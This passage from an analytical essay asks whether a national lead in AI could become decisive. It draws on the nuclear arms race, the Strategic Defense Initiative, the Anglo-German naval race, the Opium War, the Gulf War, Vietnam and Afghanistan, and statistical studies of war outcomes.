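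*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the disagreement arises because different crises work in different ways. A crisis in which one side could gain by striking first isn't much like one in which both sides mainly fear an accident. An average across crises would then depend on which ones the researcher includes.

Kroenig has since defended his view in a book, arguing that a superior state can threaten to kill more of its enemy's people than the enemy can kill in return. In an H-Diplo/ISSF review roundtable, the nuclear strategist Charles Glaser replied that this doesn't overturn the standard analysis of superiority between states that can destroy each other. Even if Kroenig is right, superiority brings a better outcome in an occasional crisis, which is far from domination. This advantage may also be temporary. The Soviet Union sped up its missile programme after the Cuban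 missile crisis so that it would not have to back down again.

### How safe the Soviet deterrent was

Counting warheads may understate the American lead, because accuracy and intelligence improved even as the numbers became equal. Putting several warheads on each missile reduced the number of missiles needed for a first strike. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one, but a single missile with ten warheads can destroy five.

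The way the two sides based their warheads favoured the United States. *Negotiating Primacy* cites American estimates that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, and 20 percent in submarines. The United States had 24 percent on land and 50 percent in submarines, which were much harder to find.

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s made many Americans feel vulnerable and led to a huge American build-up. Soviet documents later showed that American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which could not have carried out the attack that American officials feared. Neither side could measure the balance of forces well, and each responded to a threat that was partly imaginary.

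Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. Green's later book uses this argument to explain why two states that could already destroy each other kept competing. According to an H-Diplo roundtable, the book argues that nuclear stalemate is more fragile than the theory of the nuclear revolution assumes, so an advantage can reassure allies, help in a crisis and put pressure on an opponent's resources.

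This is the best evidence that a technological lead can become more dangerous even as the numerical lead disappears, but it doesn't show that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s the Soviets had around 10,000 strategic warheads. If an American attack had destroyed 98 percent of them, 200 would have remained, and McNamara calculated that 100 large ones could destroy more than half of a country's industry. Soviet commanders could also have launched their silo-based missiles on warning, before American warheads arrived. American leaders never behaved as if they thought a disarming strike would work.

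### Whether spending broke the Soviet Union

The leader might also win without fighting, if the follower ruins itself trying to keep up. Some Americans believe the United States beat the Soviet Union this way with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983 and critics called Star Wars. On their account, SDI confronted Soviet leaders with a technological race that their country's economy could not sustain, forcing them to make concessions and finally accept defeat.

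In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tested this claim against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. At first the industry tried to match the programme. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons. But many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and their designers had relabelled them to get money. Most never got past the design stage. The most spectacular, a mock-up of a laser battle station, failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

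The Soviet Union then chose cheaper ways to defeat an American defence, including missiles that burned for a shorter time, missile bodies that rotated to spread a laser's heat, and interceptors to shoot down the defence's satellites. One design gave a large missile eight second stages, so the defence would face many targets soon after launch. Most of these measures used proven technology. The Soviet Union put one satellite interceptor into service in 1991, but it kept the missile changes as contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. Podvig finds no sign that SDI or the Soviet response measurably strained the Soviet economy, but he thinks SDI made arms control harder. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, for instance, the Soviet Union offered large cuts in its missiles and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

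The sums support him. The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI over ten years. Matching that dollar for dollar would have added little more than 1 percent to Soviet military costs as the CIA measured them. A full deployment would have cost far more, and we can't rule out from one adviser's papers that Soviet leaders privately feared it. But by 1987 they had decided that they could counter SDI cheaply, and that year they stopped making limits on it a condition for agreement.

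A broader version of the claim, which blames the arms race as a whole, is more plausible because military spending took 14 percent of output in an economy that had nearly stopped growing. Yet the CIA found that this share had stayed about the same since 1965, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported in 1989 that Soviet military spending had risen by 3 percent in 1988, about the usual rate. The American build-up of the 1980s did not cause a surge in Soviet spending that could explain when the collapse came. Falling oil prices, failed reforms and nationalist movements explain the timing better.

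The Soviet collapse didn't give the United States a decisive advantage either. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and could still destroy every large American city. Even after Russia's economy shrank by about two fifths, the United States could not disarm it.

### Bombs that do not build bombs

Atomic bombs did not help design their successors, and nobody could sell their services to fund more, so the American lead lacked both of the feedbacks that might make an AI lead compound. The lead grew only when people decided to spend more, and it stopped growing when they saw no use for a larger one. Forty years of greater American wealth refute the idea that a richer power must eventually dominate, but they are weak evidence about a technology that improves itself. The four-year lag on the atomic bomb amounted to four years of progress at the ordinary pace of research. If AI made research ten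 times as fast, the same lag would amount to forty years of progress, roughly the time between the biplanes of the First World War and the first intercontinental missile.

Each new bomb also needed its own plutonium, so the American monopoly ended before there were enough bombs to win a war. An AI developer can copy a finished model onto all its chips within hours, so it would not need eight years to go from a first working system to a large force. Its limits would be the number of chips and the time it takes to build whatever machines the AI designs.

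Rivals could see nuclear progress more easily than they can see progress in software. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within five days, and satellites later let each side count the other's silos. The Soviet Union knew roughly how far behind it was and how much it had to build. An AI laboratory can improve its models without changing its buildings in any way a satellite could detect.

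The threshold that limited the United States' advantage still applies, however. An AI leader's nuclear rivals already have the warheads that the Soviet Union took decades to build, and they don't need equally good AI to keep a few hundred of them safe, unless AI makes hiding them much harder. Today's leader therefore starts with a faster-moving technology than the United States had in 1949, but faces a much better defended opponent.

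## Naval races, unequal wars and the statistics of victory

Before 1945, no weaker power could protect itself with a few hundred nuclear warheads, so a lead in conventional weapons should have mattered more than a lead did in the nuclear arms race. Britain's naval race with Germany is a good test because the two countries competed for more than a decade in one kind of weapon that both could count.

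### The lead Britain had to keep buying

Germany's Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 committed it to building a large battle fleet. The website Weapons and Warfare puts the cost of the first programme at 58 million marks a year, less than £3 million. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned the fleet without expecting to outbuild Britain. He wanted two German battleships for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*. That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he thought Britain would then have to treat it as an equal world power.

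Britain spent about £29 million on its navy in 1900, £40 million in 1910 and £47 million in 1914. Germany spent about £7 million, £21 million and £22 million in the same years. The ratio of British to German spending fell from about 4:1 in 1900 to 2:1 in 1910 and was still about 2:1 in 1914.

Britain also devalued its own fleet in 1906 by launching HMS Dreadnought, which had steam turbines and ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four. Britain had roughly twice as many modern battleships of the older type as Germany, and the new design made them all obsolete. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, concludes that this eliminated Britain's existing advantage. But Britain could hardly have prevented it, since the American and Japanese navies were already planning similar ships. Going first at least gave Britain a head start on the new type.

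When equipment goes out of date quickly, a lead depends mostly on recent spending. Suppose a leader has 50 ships and a follower has 10, and a new design makes all 60 worthless. If the leader builds six new ships a year and the follower builds four, the ratio drops at once from 5:1 to 1.5:1. A country with a huge stock of AI chips could lose much of its lead in the same way if a new kind of chip made the old ones too expensive to run.

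The table adds up the yearly counts of dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster ships with similar guns) in History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* (2025). The lag is how many years earlier Britain had reached the German total.

| Year | British ships | German ships | Ratio | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 to 1 | 5 | 1 year |
| 1910 | 16 | 10 | 1.6 to 1 | 6 | 1 year |
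| 1912 | 27 | 18 | 1.5 to 1 | 9 | 1 year |
| 1914 | 38 | 24 | 1.6 to 1 | 14 | 2 years |

The gap nearly tripled, but the ratio settled at about 1.6 to 1 and Germany was never more than about two years behind. The research equation predicts this pattern for two rivals whose budgets stay in roughly the same proportion, although building ships is very different from doing research.

Britain held its lead by responding each time Germany sped up. A German law of 1908 raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four. Many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and in 1909 the government ordered eight ships in a single year. The cost divided the cabinet, according to the Churchill Archives Centre, and the new taxes set off a constitutional crisis, but Parliament eventually passed them. German governments found it much harder to raise taxes. They also needed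 an army that could fight France and Russia, and by 1914 the army cost about four times as much as the navy. Britain had settled its disputes with both countries by 1907, so it could concentrate on Germany.

When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, short of Tirpitz's target of two thirds of the British number. According to 1914-1918-online, Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, though German naval leaders refused to admit it.

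Having more battleships did little to help Britain build the next ones. The closest thing to a feedback loop was the export trade, since foreign navies paid British yards to build dreadnoughts, which kept skilled workers employed. In August 1914 Britain seized two ships that the Ottoman Empire had ordered. The seizure enlarged the British fleet slightly but also helped push the Ottomans into the war on Germany's side.

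Britain's lead in battleships was still useful. It helped Britain blockade Germany, whose battle fleet spent most of the war in port. But Germany, which had lost the battleship race, turned to submarines, which were much cheaper and nearly cut off Britain's food supply. In April 1917 they sank more than 850,000 tons of shipping. Dreadnoughts were of little use against them, and Britain had to save its supply lines by sending merchant ships in escorted convoys.

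### The First Opium War

The First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 is a stronger example of decisive technology. Britain defeated China, whose economy was about four times as large, with never more than about 20,000 men there. In January 1841 British forces captured the forts guarding the river to Canton without losing a man, helped by *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could tow warships against the wind and fight in shallow water. By August 1842 British ships had sailed up the Yangtze to Nanjing. The Chinese government agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

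The size of the technological gap depends on the weapon. Many Chinese soldiers had matchlocks, guns fired with a smouldering cord, which European armies had mostly abandoned by about 1700, so the gap in firearms was about 140 years. But China was building its own steam warships by the late 1860s, about thirty years after *Nemesis*. The age of a follower's weapons can therefore greatly overstate how long it needs to copy a new one. Japan had no steam warships when an American squadron arrived in 1853, but it destroyed most of Russia's battle fleet in 1905.

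The war shows that a large enough gap in technology can outweigh a much bigger economy and population. But it fits awkwardly into an argument about spending, because the winner had fewer total resources. Britain also gained far less than domination. It won trading rights and an island, and went to war with China again in 1856 to get more. It gained no comparable advantage over France or Russia, which had similar weapons.

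### What decided the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's favourite example is the one-sided victory over Iraq in 1991, which he attributes to equipment twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. For tanks, that is true of only some of the fighting.

| American tank | Iraqi tank | Difference in age |
|---|---|---|
| M1A1 (1985) | T-55 (1958) | 27 years |
| M1A1 (1985) | T-72 (1973) | 12 years |
| M60A1 (1962), used by the Marines | T-55 (1958) | 4 years |

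The gap was larger in the air. The American F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981. Russia did not fly a stealth fighter until 2010 and China until 2011, and Iraq had no comparable aircraft.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that technology decided the 1991 Gulf War only because Iraqi forces made serious mistakes. The Coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a very one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. The closest published forecast of Coalition casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

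The air campaign can't explain this by itself. It destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the area but less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's, and the Guard were Iraq's best troops. About 2,000 tanks survived, and between 600 and 2,000 fought back. Better tanks can't explain it either, because the Marines lost fewer of their old tanks than the Army lost of its new ones, even though some of the Iraqi armoured divisions the Marines met resisted. In exercises in the California desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to highly trained opponents simulating an army with T-72s.

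In one battle, three troops of American cavalry met a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop American shells, and gunners could aim at the piles. Iraqi lookouts gave no warning. During weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their tanks and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the attack began.

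Researchers reconstructed this battle in a computer simulation and then changed the conditions. Thermal sights let American gunners see through the sandstorm, and control of the air kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | about 2 |
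| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | None | almost 50 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

American skill mattered too. When the simulated attackers kept all their technology but arrived in a straggling line, they lost more than 25 vehicles.

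In the simulation, taking away the Americans' technology hurt them about as much as correcting the Iraqis' mistakes. Aschenbrenner is right that technology made an enormous difference, since badly led armies had lost many earlier wars without losing so lopsidedly. But it made that difference because the Iraqis made mistakes, and a defender that made none could destroy most of the attacking force. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies and change little between equally skilled ones. The second half of that conclusion needs more support, because none of the runs he describes pits a defender that makes neither mistake against an attacker with neither advantage. Without that comparison, the runs don't show how much the technology was worth against a competent enemy. They also cover only one battle, fought with 1991 weapons.

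AI could affect soldiers' skill as well as their weapons. Software might plan an attack, watch for an approaching enemy or tell a crew how to dig in. This would help the leader's forces, but it might help a badly trained follower even more, because correcting mistakes as basic as Iraq's shouldn't require the world's best model. It would be much harder for AI to make an army trust the software and act on its warnings.

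The victory did not give the United States control of Iraq either. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, until an American-led invasion overthrew him.

### Wars the richer side lost

The United States had an economy at least a hundred times as large as North Vietnam's. Its troop numbers in South Vietnam peaked at about 543,000 in 1969, and its aircraft dropped more than 7 million tons of bombs on Indochina, over twice what the Allies dropped in the Second World War. The war killed about 58,000 Americans and perhaps a million Vietnamese communist fighters. American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

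The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam with weapons, and American leaders did not invade the North partly because they feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. Comparing only the American and North Vietnamese economies therefore overstates the American advantage. The United States also had much less at stake than North Vietnam, and we would expect the poorer side to commit a larger share of its resources under Hirshleifer's paradox of power.

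No great power openly armed the Taliban in Afghanistan on that scale, although they had sanctuaries in Pakistan. The United States and its Afghan allies drove them from power in about two months in 2001. The Americans stayed for twenty years, with about 100,000 troops at the peak, and spent around $2 trillion. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, as the last American forces were leaving.

These defeats are strong evidence that a rich country with far better weapons can fail to control a poor one, but weaker evidence that the poor country could have survived an all-out attack. The United States had nuclear weapons it did not use, and it withdrew because its leaders no longer thought the wars worth fighting. A state with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage might find it easier to hold territory. If machines did most of the patrolling and surveillance, fewer of its soldiers would die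 and its voters might tire of the war more slowly. The state would still need to find fighters who lived among civilians, and American drones and sensors proved inadequate for that in Afghanistan.

### How often the stronger side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger than the other. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its success rate fell steadily over the period.

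| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The measure of strength matters a great deal here. Arreguin-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the result for the stronger side because it usually had commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which that side was still at least five times as strong. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would just qualify. The measure leaves out wealth and technology. By this measure, China would count as far stronger than Britain in 1839, if we exclude Britain's Indian subjects and troops.

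The book's explanation is that wars last longer, and favour the weak, when one side fights conventionally and the other avoids open battle, for example by guerrilla warfare. According to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, while the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they took opposite ones. But a group with mountains to hide in and a population willing to feed it is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and those advantages may account for part of its success.

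Two of the 200 wars, those in Afghanistan and Iraq, began after 1999. The overall figure of 71.5 percent is correct only if both count as American victories, and the publisher's summary does describe the United States as having won in Afghanistan within months. Counting that war as a defeat would lower the figure by only half a percentage point, but it shows how much a war's recorded result can depend on when the researcher judges it.

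Military spending is closer to an investment lead than population is. Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, looked at nine conflicts between great powers over 160 years and found that the side with the higher spending won only six. Nine cases are too few to settle much, since the bigger spender would win six or more of them about a quarter of the time even if spending made no difference. If the bigger spender had a 90 percent chance of winning each conflict, it would win six or fewer about one time in twenty.

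Biddle tested the usual measures of national power, such as population, military personnel and spending, against the outcomes of twentieth-century wars, and found that they predicted the winner hardly better than a coin toss. In his view, an army's survival depends on how well it uses cover, spreads out and coordinates its different arms, and superior numbers are of little use to an army that can't do these things.

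Michael Beckley, a political scientist, reached a much more favourable conclusion about resources. In his analysis of 381 battles between 1898 and 1987, described in the Wilson Quarterly (2010), the side with the higher income per head consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. Once Beckley took income into account, culture and education no longer explained who fought well, and democracy even seemed to be a handicap. A rich country has better equipment, roads and technicians, while a poor one can spend heavily on its army and still be unable to maintain its aircraft.

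Beckley later argued that analysts should measure net resources, or what a country has left after feeding, policing and governing its people. As a rough measure, he multiplied total output by output per head, and reported that this identified the winners of wars and disputes better than total output or the standard index of national power. In the 1840s China had about four times Britain's output but only about a quarter of its output per head. Beckley's measure therefore puts the two countries roughly equal, which is much closer to what happened than a fourfold Chinese lead, though it still doesn't predict an easy British victory.

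The same measure puts the American advantage over China in 2025 at about 10 to 1 when output is converted at market exchange rates, and at a little over 2 to 1 when it is adjusted for lower Chinese prices. Neither figure includes nuclear weapons, and a 10 to 1 advantage has not allowed the United States to dominate China.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Beckley's 2010 study measures which side fights better in a battle, while Arreguin-Toft looks at which side gets its way in a war. The United States could win most of its battles in Vietnam, as its wealth would suggest, and still lose the war. That defeat isn't really a counterexample to a finding about battles, though the Wilson Quarterly reports that Beckley treats Vietnam as an exception to his rule.

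The studies also define strength differently. A large, poor country looks strong if researchers multiply population by number of soldiers, and much weaker if they use income per head. Biddle's coin-toss result concerns crude totals, so it doesn't contradict findings based on a better measure that combines wealth and efficiency.

Biddle attributes success in war to skill and Beckley attributes it to economic development, but rich countries can usually afford more training, so development may work partly through skill. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart where wealth and skill don't go together. Iraq had plenty of modern equipment in 1991 and used it badly, while North Vietnam was very poor and fought well. The same spending lead in AI would bring more power against an opponent like Iraq than against one like North Vietnam.

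Governments also misjudge their own strength. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states won more than 70 percent of the wars they started before 1900, but only about a third of those they have started since 1945. They assume that states start wars because they expect to win, and infer that miscalculation has become much more common. If they are right, a government might act on an AI lead that it wrongly believes to be decisive.

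### The rivalries that left no record

All these samples leave out cases in which one side gave in before a contest began. Suppose there are 100 pairs of very unequal rivals. In 80 of them, the weaker side sees that it would lose and gives in. In the other 20, the weaker side fights because it has good terrain, a powerful ally or a cause it is willing to die for, and it wins 10 of those wars. A study of the wars would find that the stronger side wins half the time, although it got its way in 90 of the 100 cases. The falling success rate that Arreguin-Toft found could therefore mean that weak states have become harder to beat, that more of the easy targets now give in without a war, or that stronger states attack fewer easy targets.

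Arms races have the same problem, because a country that can't hope to keep up has little reason to enter one. In economists' models of patent races, too, the follower sometimes drops out as soon as it falls behind. Britain had outbuilt Germany, but after the First World War it chose not to race the much richer United States, and in the Washington treaty of 1922 it accepted equality in battleships. The United States seems to have gained this through its greater spending power, without a race or a war, although Britain could concede more easily because it did not expect the United States to attack it. Japan also gave way without a fight in 1854, when it faced American steam warships and opened two ports.

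Long rivalries are also overrepresented, because a rivalry ends when one side wins outright. The ancient Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Each conquest could add land, taxes and soldiers for the next, a feedback that Britain's dreadnoughts and America's atomic bombs lacked. A study limited to rivalries that lasted forty years would miss cases like this, in which a lead compounded until no rival was left.

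The Cold War showed that a large and lasting lead need not become decisive. Estimating how often such leads fail to become decisive would require a list of unequal rivalries that includes those in which the weaker side conceded before an arms race or war began. Many of those would look like ordinary diplomacy, and historians may never have recorded them as contests.
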